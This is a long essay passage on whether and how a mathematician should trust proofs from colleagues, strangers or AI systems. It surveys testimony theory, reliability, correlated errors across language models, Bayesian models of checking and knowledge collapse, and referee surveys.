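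On this view, Ana's colleague and the unknown author have both asserted the lemma, but the AI system has not. If the colleague got the pages from an AI system, checked them and sent them on as correct, Ana can treat the lemma as the colleague's claim, because the colleague has vouched for the pages.

But this groups the unknown author with the colleague, although Ana may know far more about the AI system's record than about the stranger's. A commitment from someone whose competence she can't judge gives her little reason to believe the lemma, which is Lackey's objection to the assurance view. Sparrow and Flenady concede that a person may vouch for a machine without being able to explain how it works, and that it may be enough for someone of proven judgement to have observed it to be reliable over time. But if the machine's record entitles the voucher to believe its output, it should entitle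 Ana too, provided she can see that record. The voucher then gives her someone to complain to, which is valuable but is not a further reason to think the lemma true.

Some philosophers also reject the premise. According to Peter Graham's abstract for UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that chatbots have minds and perform full speech acts. If they were right, and chatbots could also be responsible for what they assert, Sparrow and Flenady's conclusion wouldn't follow. But few people currently accept that chatbots can be responsible in this way.

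### Widening the concept of testimony

People learn things from machines that talk, but Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, thinks the usual theories of testimony can't describe this because they assume a human speaker. These theories require a speaker who intends to tell someone something, whom others can judge rational and responsible, and whom it makes sense to trust, not just rely on. Elizabeth Fricker, for instance, calls recorded train announcements "fake testimony", although she accepts that passengers can reasonably believe them.

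Freiman proposes a separate concept, *AI-testimony*, for what AI systems produce, without claiming that they meet these requirements. A person gains knowledge by AI-testimony when four conditions hold. The output states a proposition or lets the person infer one. An AI system generated the output, and an algorithm delivered it with no other human directly involved. The person experiences it much as they would experience a human's testimony, and the proposition is true. A phone that reads out your brother's text message fails the second condition because your brother composed the message, and a defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction fails it too. A virtual assistant that looks up the number of Covid vaccinations and puts the answer into a sentence passes. Responsibility still belongs to people, but Freiman leaves open how to divide it among the many who helped build and run the system.

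Ana can use Freiman's term for the third version of her situation, but it doesn't settle whether she should believe the lemma. None of the four conditions requires the system to be reliable. If a chatbot guessed the lemma and happened to be right, the guess would meet all four, though hardly anyone would say that Ana had gained knowledge. The concept needs some further condition about how the system arrived at its output, and the obvious candidate is that the system usually gets such things right.

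Ted Mark, who spoke at the UC Irvine conference, suggests treating language models as reporters of what some expert would say. A reader may believe the output if the expert is an authority on the subject and has asserted the claim, and if the model reliably reports the assertion. This works well when Ana asks for a standard theorem from a textbook, but it fails for a new lemma because no expert has asserted it yet.

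### Measured reliability

People believe a thermometer because it has a good record, even though it has no intentions and nobody can hold it to its word. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view of AI systems, arguing that they can produce justified outputs without understanding truth as long as they reliably track it. The paper would base trust on a system's demonstrated competence and on its claims being open to refutation. On this view, Ana should judge her three sources the same way, by how often each has been right.

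It is hard to decide which record to use. A thermometer's next reading is much like its last, but a new lemma may be nothing like the problems on which someone tested the AI system. For example, a system might solve nine in ten of the problems within its reach and write a convincing wrong proof for one in ten of those it fails to solve. On a test of 100 problems that are all within its reach, it solves 90 and writes one convincing wrong proof, so about 99% of its apparent proofs are correct. On 100 open problems, of which only ten are within its reach, the same system solves nine and writes about nine convincing wrong proofs for the other 91, so about half of its apparent proofs are wrong. Whether a proof comes from an AI system or a stranger, Ana should be fairly confident in it if her lemma is a routine variation on known results, and much less so if specialists have been stuck on it for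 years.

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, also worry that a source can be reliable on average without recognising when it is unreliable. They want systems to signal their limits in each case and to let users inspect and contest the basis of each claim. A chatbot's diagnosis may fall far short of the second requirement, while a readable proof meets it almost automatically because the proof itself is the basis of the claim.

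Nikolaj Pedersen's objection, in another of the UC Irvine talks, goes further. Many philosophers think that a true belief is knowledge only if it is *safe*, meaning that it could not easily have been false. Image classifiers can mislabel a picture after pixel changes that no human would notice, so Pedersen argues that many true beliefs people get from AI systems are not safe. If a slight rewording of Ana's question would have produced an equally confident disproof of the lemma, she was lucky to get the truth. This is a good reason not to rely on a single answer that she can't check. But the strength of the objection depends on how fragile the particular system is, and evidence about image classifiers doesn't establish how fragile a system that writes proofs is.

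Treating AI systems as instruments is the most useful of the four answers for someone who hasn't read the proof, because it leads them to look for evidence about whether the claim is true. This approach may not suit every technology. At the same conference, John Greco compared models that treat an AI system as an instrument, an agent, an extension of its user or part of a group, and suspected that different models would fit different systems.

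### Accepting the output by default

In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Their computer checked far more cases than anybody wanted to check by hand. Two years later Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician had seen a proof. As Tanswell and Berg explain in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, he argued that a computer experiment had filled a gap in the argument, so mathematicians knew the theorem only from empirical evidence, as they might know a fact of physics.

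Burge disagreed, drawing on an analogy with memory. Halfway through a long proof, a mathematician remembers proving a lemma yesterday and carries on. The mathematician isn't running an experiment on their own brain, and the proof doesn't include a step about the reliability of human memory. As Malmgren explains in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, Burge thinks memory keeps the justification available without adding to it. He thinks understanding what other people say works the same way, and that people may rely on such resources unless they have a reason for doubt.

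Burge extended this to Appel and Haken's program, which carried out their own reasoning faster than they could. They knew its method and could in principle have said, at any moment, which map it was checking and what step it was performing. They had to test the machine to be sure it worked, but the tests were no more part of the proof than a test of a mathematician's memory would be. They were entitled to accept the result unless they had reason to suspect a malfunction.

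Burge's argument doesn't cover a language model. The model's developers know how they trained it and can read every number inside it, but they generally can't say how it judged a step in a proof to be valid. It isn't carrying out reasoning that its users have already understood, so Ana has no default right of this kind to accept its ten pages. The argument does cover a proof checker, whose rules people know. If the AI system also supplies a formal proof and Lean accepts it, Ana can rely on the checker by default even though she doesn't know how the AI system found the proof. She still needs to confirm that the formal statement is the lemma she wanted.

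Someone might appeal instead to Burge's broader Acceptance Principle, which rests on the idea that intelligible statements normally come from a rational source. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, deny that language models are rational sources. They say the models complete patterns in text, so an answer's plausibility replaces any evaluation of whether it is true. They also argue that larger models become more fluent without becoming more valid, which is hard to reconcile with the formal proofs of famous theorems that AI agents wrote in 2026. But Ana doesn't need to settle what goes on inside the model, because the principle doesn't apply when there is reason for doubt, and the fact that AI systems write convincing wrong proofs is such a reason. She still has to ask how often that happens on problems like hers.

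### What changes when the reader can follow the proof

So far Ana has been judging the source, but she could also read the ten pages. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, say that mathematicians value proofs because they provide "non-testimonial reasons" for belief. A reader can in principle check a proof without trusting anybody. Once Ana has followed every step, she believes the lemma because of the argument and no longer needs to know who sent it or how often that source is right.

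According to De Toffoli and Duede, a proof can do this only if people can understand and share it. Nobody can follow the vast formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis the way Ana follows ten pages. A mathematician who accepts that theorem may have excellent reasons for believing it, but they come from outside the argument, because the mathematician is relying on a program and on the people who confirmed that the formal statement means what it should.

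The Miller–Rabin primality test shows that high reliability isn't enough to make a result a proof. A computer repeatedly picks a random smaller number and uses it to look for a sign that a huge number isn't prime. A number that isn't prime passes each round with a probability of at most one in four, so the chance that it passes fifty rounds is less than one in 10³⁰. This is far smaller than the chance of a mistake in most published proofs, but mathematicians still don't call the result a proof. Kenny Easwaran explains this by arguing that a proof must be *transferable*, meaning that an expert can become convinced just by considering its steps. The test doesn't meet this standard because someone who reads a record of it also has to trust that the computer picked its numbers at random.

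If Easwaran is right, whether a proof is transferable depends on its text. Ana's ten pages are transferable whether a colleague or an AI system wrote them. A one-line message saying that the lemma is true is not transferable, however reliable the colleague or AI system that sent it. The classification of finite simple groups has human authors, but no individual could survey the whole of it. De Toffoli and Duede's complaint therefore applies to proofs that are too long or too obscure for readers, and many AI proofs are neither.

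A reader can follow a proof and still be wrong about whether it is correct. De Toffoli wrote in *Proofs for a Price* (2024) that proofs "do not wear their correctness on their sleeve" and that mathematicians need help checking them. Ana might miss a mistake on page seven, so a colleague's separate reading or a formal check would still give her more reason to believe the lemma.

### Whether the author matters after all

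Tanswell and Berg argue that proofs by language models can never give proper mathematical justification, even if the models become arbitrarily reliable. One of their arguments adapts a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Any finite list of sums fits both addition and "quaddition", a made-up operation that matches addition up to some enormous number and then gives different answers. A model learns from finitely many examples, so it may have picked up something other than the mathematician's concept. It might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on the 1,389th line of a proof, and no amount of past success could rule this out.

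The same seems to be true of people, who also learn from finitely many examples. Tanswell and Berg answer that people share a biology and a culture and have long experience of agreeing with one another, whereas language models are known to respond in strange and arbitrary ways. But that answer depends on how models behave, and Tanswell and Berg's evidence comes mostly from GPT-4 and other early systems. As models improve, their answer gives less support to a difference in kind between models and human colleagues. The argument is also about whether to trust unchecked output, and a reader who checks the output can see an error such as 2 + 2 = 5 on line 1,389.

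Tanswell and Berg anticipate the objection that a proof is a proof whoever wrote it. They accept that a language model can produce the kind of text that one mathematician could check, but say that for proofs of any considerable complexity the checking is largely a mirage. They use the writer Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for an arrangement in which the machine does the thinking and a person watches for mistakes. People are bad at watching for mistakes, and get worse as mistakes become rarer. Mathematicians often check a human proof by asking whether the overall idea makes sense and whether the author used suitable tools, and they know where colleagues tend to slip. A language model may make a mistake in a routine passage that no competent person would get wrong, and its polished style makes the mistake harder to notice.

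This is a good reason for Ana to read the AI system's pages more slowly than her colleague's, but it doesn't show that she would end up with a different kind of justification. Tanswell and Berg ask whether anyone could doubt Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes because somebody might have tampered with the machinery that produced it. Nobody would, even if a chatbot had printed it, because the proof is a few lines long and a reader can take it all in. The author matters more as a proof gets longer, since the reader is more likely to miss something. A specialist who reads carefully can probably take in all of a ten-page proof.

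*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) offers a little evidence on what such a reader would face. It reports that AI systems tend to build proofs up from basic facts instead of citing established results, and suggests this may be why the proofs are wordy and dwell on local details. Such proofs would give Ana more steps to check but fewer outside theorems to take on trust. The pattern is partly predictable, so readers can learn to expect it, but the finding does not show whether the systems' mistakes also fall in predictable places.

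### Belief, credit and blame

Before Ana reads the pages, her belief should depend on how often each source is right about problems like this one and whether anyone has checked the argument. Responsibility also matters as evidence, because her colleague would be embarrassed to have sent her a false lemma and so has probably been careful. After she has read the pages and followed them, the source should make little difference, except to where she looks for mistakes and how many times she looks. Whether the author intended to tell her anything, or worked hard on the proof, has no bearing on whether the lemma is true.

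Many mathematicians still feel that it matters whether a person or an AI system wrote a paper. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) describes a case from late September 2026, when a journal asked one of the pair for a quick opinion on a prominent mathematician's paper. He came to suspect that an AI system had written all of it, and a vague disclosure at the end didn't settle the matter. He felt instinctively that the paper ought to meet different standards, though he wasn't worried that the results were wrong. Hadari and Koberda ask why anyone should care which of two identical papers came from an AI system. Part of their answer is that mathematicians get credit for papers, which leads to prestige and jobs. Another part is that readers used to presume that whoever wrote a proof had understood it.

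Losing that presumption has a drawback. If the colleague wrote the ten pages, Ana can ask whether the lemma survives a weaker hypothesis, and expect an answer from someone who has thought about it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on AI proofs, proposes that mathematicians not accept a machine's proof until it comes with an explanation. The essay quotes Levent Doğan of Munich, who responded to a similar proposal by asking why anyone should assume that AI systems will become extremely good at proving theorems but stay unable to explain them. Ana could ask the AI system her question too. The essay's condition makes sense as a rule for what journals should publish, but it is too strict as a rule for belief, since people have good reason to believe many theorems that they can't explain.

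Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that a proof's value to mathematicians doesn't come from its being correct in the sense that someone could formalize it. They describe a thought experiment by Yehuda Rav, in which an oracle rules on the truth of any mathematical statement. Rav thought this would end mathematics, because mathematicians invent their concepts and methods while looking for proofs. Weatherall and Wolfson add that some incorrect proofs have been exceptionally valuable. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem was wrong, but Appel and Haken built on its method a century later. Correctness still matters to Ana, who only wants to use the lemma, but she could have every reason to believe it and still have learned very little from the proof.

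The three sources differ most if Ana publishes and the lemma turns out to be false. She could fairly complain to her colleague, and to the unknown author if she can find them. Sparrow and Flenady are right that she can't complain to the AI system in the same way. She vouched for the lemma by using it under her own name, so her readers will blame her. That seems fair for ten pages she could have checked, but it would be much less fair to a junior co-author whose name was on a thousand pages of AI-generated argument. Sparrow and Flenady warn about this kind of case, in which people have to answer for claims they were never able to vouch for.

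## Mathematical models of trust, checking and shared error

Mathematical models can calculate exactly, for simplified cases, how much other people's checks are worth to someone who relies on them. They also help explain why a community might check some results many times and others never. The communities in these models are imaginary, so the numbers are useful for comparing situations but don't estimate how often real experts go wrong.

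### How much agreement is worth

Suppose Ana, the number theorist with the ten-page lemma, shows it to a colleague, who says it is correct. How much this should raise her confidence depends on how often he approves correct proofs compared with wrong ones. If he approves 80% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones, the ratio of these rates, called the *likelihood ratio*, is 4. By Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability, Ana should multiply her earlier odds that the lemma is correct by 4. If she had given it a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, the odds are now even.

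Goldman applied this calculation to several experts who agree. If three colleagues judge independently, their ratios multiply, and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. That raises the odds from 1 to 4 to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. If the second and third colleagues just repeat whatever the first says, they would approve a wrong proof whenever he did, so each of them contributes a ratio of 1. The total stays at 4, and Ana's probability stays at 50%. Goldman calls someone who repeats another's judgment like this a non-discriminating reflector.

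The calculation depends on who has copied whom, which Ana will usually know poorly. Real colleagues fall somewhere between copying and judging independently. A mathematician who normally defers to a famous colleague, but would speak up about an obvious gap, adds a little evidence. People can also make the same mistake without talking to each other, for instance because they learned the subject from the same textbook.

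In an invented example, three referees each overlook a certain kind of error 20% of the time. If they are independent, all three miss it 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If instead they share one blind spot half the time, so that either all of them catch the error or none does, all three miss it ½ × 20% + ½ × 0.8%, or about 10% of the time. Three referees are then only about twice as good as one. Seven more with the same blind spot would hardly help, because the shared half contributes 10% however many people read the paper. On the same assumption, Ana's ratio of 64 shrinks to about 6.

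The one-half figure is made up, and the answer depends almost entirely on it. But the example suggests looking for a checker who makes mistakes for different reasons, such as someone from another field, before adding another specialist with the same training.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

It is hard to measure how often human referees share a blind spot, since a paper seldom has more than one or two referees. It is much easier with AI models, because researchers can ask them all the same thousands of questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On the first leaderboard, the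 models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the second, where most questions had more options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that trend continues, the best models may be the least useful for checking one another. Kim and colleagues also had one model mark the others' answers. It scored models weaker than itself too highly, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake.

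*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested the popular method of asking several models and taking the majority answer. The best single model got 90.5% of the questions right, while a vote among 15 models got 84.3%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so most of the vote's errors were on questions that some model had answered correctly. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

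Some of the agreement between models may not be error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models answered wrongly. On a few of these, nearly every model chose the same "wrong" option, sometimes because the test itself was flawed. Most of these measurements also concern whether two models that are both wrong are wrong in the same way. The referee example depends on how often all the checkers fail together, and the Colombian vote is better evidence about that. Choosing among options also differs greatly from finding a gap in a proof, so none of these percentages applies directly to AI refereeing.

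In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) describes a sensible way to work with this uncertainty. He gives a promising AI argument to two or three other models, asks them to find what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. He doesn't count their agreement as independent confirmation, but their objections often save him time. Objections are more useful to him because they identify a step he can check, whereas approval does not.

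### What a filter lets through

The quality of accepted papers depends on the quality of submissions as well as on the refereeing. Suppose a share q of submitted papers is correct, and the referees pass a share s of the correct papers and a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted papers that are correct is then qs / (qs + (1 − q)f). In the invented example below, the referees pass 95% of correct papers and 20% of wrong ones.

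| | Few papers, mostly correct | Many papers, mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct submissions | 800 | 2,000 |
| Correct papers that pass | 760 | 1,900 |
| Wrong papers that pass | 40 | 1,600 |
| Correct share of accepted papers | 95% | 54% |

The referees are equally accurate in both columns. A reader who had learned to rely on the journal when 95% of its papers were correct could not notice the change from the refereeing itself. To get back to 95%, the referees would have to pass only 1.25% of wrong papers instead of 20%. A second, independent round of refereeing on the papers that passed would raise the share of correct papers to about 85%, but it would take another 3,500 reviews.

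The pass rates would be unlikely to stay fixed. Referees with ten times as many papers would probably spend less time on each, and wrong papers are harder to spot when AI has polished the writing. On the other hand, editors can save a great deal of work by rejecting whole classes of paper, although they will also reject the rare correct one. The reviewer who declined to look for the error in Fukui's magic-squares paper relied almost entirely on q, the share of such claims that turn out to be right.

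A proof assistant brings f close to zero for errors of logic, but not for formal statements that mean something other than the author intended. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, argue that only accumulated testing of the definitions can give confidence that a statement has its intended meaning, so we can never be as certain of that as we are of the proof itself.

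### Errors in what a result rests on

Later papers build on accepted ones. Suppose a theorem rests on 50 published results, each 99% likely to be right. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. To raise that to 95%, each result would have to be about 99.9% likely to be right. An error in one paper can also spread to papers that depend on it, as a sign error did to two papers in 2026.

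Checks by several referees are worth more when their failures are independent, but a chain of results is more likely to hold when its errors occur together. If the 50 results all came from one careful group and were either all right or all wrong, the chance that they were all right would be 99%. The 60% figure also underestimates the chance that the theorem is true, because authors often use only part of what they cite, and mathematicians can often repair a wrong proof or find another.

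The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a single proof. If a reader has a one in a thousand chance of going wrong at each step, a proof of just over 700 steps is more likely than not to contain a mistake. Yet mathematicians are very sure of many longer proofs. In *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, Viteri and DeDeo (2020) tried to explain why.

Part of their answer is that a proof is a network, not a single chain. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of failing. A chain of 20 steps fails about 18% of the time, but if two independent chains of 10 steps lead to the same conclusion, both fail less than 1% of the time. The rest of the answer is that a conclusion can also be evidence for its premises. A proof that 1 + 1 = 2 from abstract axioms mostly gives people confidence in the axioms, since nobody doubted the sum.

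Viteri and DeDeo turned this into a simulation, using a formula that physicists developed for magnets. Each claim in the proof is either believed or doubted, and is more likely to be believed when the claims linked to it are. The probability of any pattern of belief and doubt is proportional to exp(β Σ tᵢtⱼ), where the sum runs over linked pairs of claims, t is 1 for a believed claim and −1 for a doubted one, and β measures how strongly one claim supports another. A given β corresponds to an error rate of 1/(1 + e^(2β)) at each step, so a β of about 2.3 means one mistake in a hundred steps.

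They ran the model on 48 proofs written in Coq, a proof assistant like Lean, and on four human texts, by Euclid, Apollonius, Spinoza and Wiles. As the error rate fell, belief jumped from uncertainty to near-certainty at a threshold instead of rising steadily. At an error rate of one step in a hundred, the simulated reader was more than 99% sure of most of the Coq theorems, although some of these proofs had over 20,000 claims. Such confidence is possible because a few claims are used hundreds of times, which creates many routes between distant parts of a proof. Confidence in Wiles's proof reached only about 94%, partly because he wrote for experts and didn't mention every common lemma he relied on. Too much faith in the conclusion also weakened the effect, because belief then flowed only downwards from the theorem, and good axioms could no longer support the theorem.

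This model explains how people become confident but does not show that they are right. Viteri and DeDeo warn that mathematicians could become convinced of a false theorem in the same explosive way if its consequences looked reasonable. They had no wrong proofs to compare with the correct ones, so they could not tell whether wrong proofs are structured differently. Until somebody makes that comparison, it is hard for others to use a mathematician's feeling that a long proof fits together as evidence that the proof is correct.

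### How credit spreads researchers over problems

The calculations so far assume that somebody does the checking, but whether anybody does depends on what researchers gain from it. Philosophers have studied this with models borrowed from economics. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, began with the problem that if every researcher sensibly chooses the most promising approach, nobody tries the others. In the 1920s and 1930s, for example, geophysicists seemed to have shown that continents could not move. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift, which was fortunate for the field even if it was unreasonable of them.

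Kitcher imagined N chemists choosing between two methods for finding the structure of a molecule. If n of them use method 1, their chance of success is p₁(1 − e^−kn), where p₁ is the highest chance the method can reach and k measures how quickly extra people help. Method 2 has the same form with a lower maximum, p₂. The community does best when the number using method 1 is (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k, but chemists who care only about being right all choose method 1.

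Now suppose the chemists want a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Each chemist's chance of winning falls as more people use the same method, so some will choose the less promising one. The division becomes stable when about p₁N / (p₁ + p₂) of them are using method 1. With invented figures of 100 chemists, k = 0.1, p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.3, the best division puts 53 chemists on method 1 and gives an 89% chance of success. Among the prize-seekers, 67 use method 1, and the chance of success is also about 89%. The high-minded chemists all use method 1 and have a 60% chance.

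Ambition doesn't always work this well. If a method needs a minimum number of people to make progress, a single chemist has no reason to switch to it. Kitcher suggested that laboratory heads who can move a whole team at once might solve this problem.

Scientists are usually rewarded under the *priority rule*, which gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explained the rule as a way to divide researchers among competing programmes so that society benefits most. A researcher who joins a programme late, when others will probably finish first, can expect little credit and so has reason to join a different one.

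Both accounts assume that researchers know what everyone else is working on and how likely each project is to succeed. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, tested this with 500 simulated researchers who chose between an easy and a hard project. When they could see everyone's choices, they divided themselves sensibly. When they could see only about half as far, most of them chose the easy project, and when they could see less than about a third as far, nobody worked on the hard one. The exact distances depend on the number of researchers. Kitcher's assumption may be reasonable for a small field in which everyone knows everyone, but the result is a serious problem for large fields.

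Kitcher's assumption that anyone could recognise an answer as right or wrong matters more for trust, because it means nobody in his community ever has to check one. If we add checking to his model as a third activity and the prize still goes only to the finder, a checker's expected reward is zero however few checkers there are, so nobody would choose to check. Romero (2017) makes this objection to Kitcher and Strevens in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, arguing that their defence of the priority rule assumes findings will hold up, while the rule itself discourages people from checking whether they do. In another paper, Romero proposes a separate profession of "confirmation researchers", whose careers would not depend on whether their results are positive.

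People do check results without reward, out of curiosity or duty, or because they want to use them. The specialists who checked de Branges's proof in Leningrad got far less fame from it than he did. But people are most likely to do this for results that are famous or useful to them, and the model predicts that the rest will go unchecked.

### When everyone hears the news at once

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied another way a community can stop checking too early. In models he published in 2007 and 2010, researchers choose between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. Each researcher uses the method that currently looks better to them, sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and revises their opinion by Bayes' rule.

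Suppose that an old treatment works half the time and a new one works either 60% or 40% of the time. Each recovery under the new treatment multiplies the odds that it is the better one by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. A doctor who is 60% confident that the new treatment is better gives it to ten patients, and four recover. Her confidence falls to 40%, and she goes back to the old treatment. Even if the new treatment is better, four or fewer recoveries in ten will happen about one time in six. If every doctor sees her results and none was more confident than she was, they all give up the new treatment, and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If only two other doctors see her results, the rest continue the trials.

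In Zollman's model, sparsely connected groups took longer to agree but were more often right when they did. In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran the model over a much wider range of settings. The advantage of less communication appeared only when learning was especially hard, with few researchers, small trials and methods that were nearly equal. Elsewhere it mostly disappeared, so the model gives little support for limiting communication among scientists. The more durable lesson is that somebody should keep testing an option for a while after it begins to look bad.

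The model also depends on researchers learning only about methods that someone is using. It fits medical trials better than mathematics, where a proof's correctness doesn't vary from one test to the next. The closest mathematical case is probably deciding whether to read a doubtful manuscript such as de Branges's.

### When relying on others uses up what they know

Copying takes less effort than checking, but someone has to produce what the others copy. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1988 that this can cancel the benefit of copying. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that correct information is worth 1 and the effort of finding it out for yourself takes away 0.2, leaving a gain of 0.8. Copiers avoid that effort, so they gain more than 0.8 on average as long as what they copy is right more than 80% of the time, and copying spreads. But the world changes, and the more copiers there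 are, the more out-of-date information they copy from one another. Copying stops spreading when copiers are right exactly 80% of the time, and then everyone gains 0.8 on average, just as they would if nobody copied.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes recent models that add AI systems. In a simulation by Collins and colleagues, people could also learn from an AI system that followed the population's average belief, and the paradox remained. It disappeared when people could work out an answer themselves after finding that a copied one had failed. In a model by Baumann and colleagues, people's welfare could fall below its level before AI. Rogers's result depends on people copying blindly. The mathematicians in the earlier sections don't quite do that, since they mostly wait until several experts have vouched for a proof.

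*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models what happens to unusual ideas. It represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. Each of 25 people can pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, or less for an AI sample that leaves out everything more than three-quarters of a standard deviation from the middle. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge, and its distance from the truth is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. People earn the amount by which their sample reduces that distance, so a sample that cuts it from 0.5 to 0.4 earns 0.1.

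Public knowledge ended up 0.09 from the truth when AI samples were no cheaper, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when they were half price. These figures assume that each new generation takes the range of ideas it inherits to be the whole range. Without that assumption, some unusual ideas still vanished, but the loss didn't grow over time. The effect was also very small when the AI samples left out only the most extreme ideas. The model shows what follows if AI systems drop unusual ideas, but it doesn't test whether they do. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) offers some hope that using a range of models can reduce the loss, though how much diversity they provide depends on how far they share the same habits.

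The most discussed model, in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), distinguishes general knowledge, such as how diseases work, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works hard on a case learns about the patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know. An AI system that gives good advice about the patient removes much of the doctor's reason to work hard, and the small contribution to general knowledge disappears too.

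The stock of general knowledge, X, measures how precisely people know the facts they share. It changes according to 1/X′ = 1/(X + E) + S, where X′ is next period's stock, E is what people's learning adds and S is how much the world changes. With invented values of S = 0.25, X = 2 and E = 2, the stock stays at 2. If AI halves E, the stock falls to about 1.7 in the next period and would eventually settle near 1.6 if E stayed at its new level. But with less general knowledge, people get less out of studying their own cases, so they study less, and E and the stock fall further.

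Whether general knowledge collapses in the model depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. If a 1% cut in the reward reduces effort by more than 4%, general knowledge can shrink to nothing and not recover, and sufficiently accurate AI makes this unavoidable. Below that threshold general knowledge does not collapse, but more accurate AI still reduces it. In both cases welfare first rises and then falls as AI becomes more accurate, so Acemoglu and colleagues consider making AI advice deliberately less precise.

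A response of 4 to 1 is very strong. Economists generally find that working hours respond far less than that to pay, although effort spent on learning may behave differently. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that nobody has measured this response. They propose measuring how effort responds to the accuracy of AI. That would be useful, but it wouldn't settle the question, because the threshold depends on how effort responds to its reward.

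They also object to the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. That assumption is hard to maintain after 2026, when Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude, settled a question that had been open for over 160 years. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider an extension in which AI produces some general knowledge by itself, and in that case general knowledge does not collapse all the way to zero. It is less clear how much a proof of seventeen million lines adds in their sense, because general knowledge in the model is what enables people to use advice. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticises the model for using identical generations that never overlap, and argues that overlapping generations would change its conclusions about stability.

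Evidence from outside the model is ambiguous. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study of Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions, which found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. The model predicts such a fall if people have stopped reasoning in public. But they may be having the same discussions in private chats and company documents, or spending the time they save on harder problems whose solutions they will share.

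Pooling what people learn raises welfare in the model however accurate the AI is. Kallel and El Louadi prefer this to making AI deliberately imprecise, which they think no government could impose. Pooling may need some care if an AI system does it. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find that systems trained on local or specialised information improve learning in every setting they consider, and that replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing.

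## Interviews and surveys on how mathematicians decide a published proof is right

Since 2008 several teams have interviewed or surveyed mathematicians about how they referee papers, read published proofs and choose which theorems to rely on. Many said they check a few parts of a proof closely and accept the rest because of who wrote it, where it appeared or how well it agrees with what they already know.

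### What referees check

Journal editors disagree about how much a referee should check. In March 2009 Geist and colleagues sent five questions to 27 editors, nine each from top, middle and lower-level journals, and 13 replied. Of the 11 who answered the question about checking, six wanted referees to check every proof in detail and five thought it was enough to check some. One of the six added that, realistically, checking some was good enough.

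On average, the editors thought that 52% of referees do a good job of checking correctness. If they are right, a paper with one referee has about an even chance of a careful check, and readers can't tell whether it got one. Editors of top journals put the figure at 61% and editors of middle-ranking journals at 42.5%, but only four editors from each group replied, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

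The editors in Greiffenhagen's study said that refereeing a paper takes them eight to ten hours on average, compared with two to six in other disciplines. Some had spent 50 hours on a paper, and one had spent about six weeks doing nothing else. All of them held the author mainly responsible for correctness, though one gave the author 100% of the responsibility and the referee 85%. Some referees' reports certified that everything was correct, while others admitted that the referee had not checked every detail but was comfortable with the overall structure. An editor who has already kept an author waiting for months may publish the paper even if the report is thin.

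Greiffenhagen (2023) reports that editors of leading mathematics journals first ask senior experts for a "quick opinion" on whether a result is important, and send only the promising papers to a referee for checking. The practice developed because submissions were increasing and checking is slow. The referee is often a younger mathematician. One editor explained that older colleagues tend to skip the paper's proof of a lemma when they can see how to prove it themselves.

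### How a referee goes through a paper

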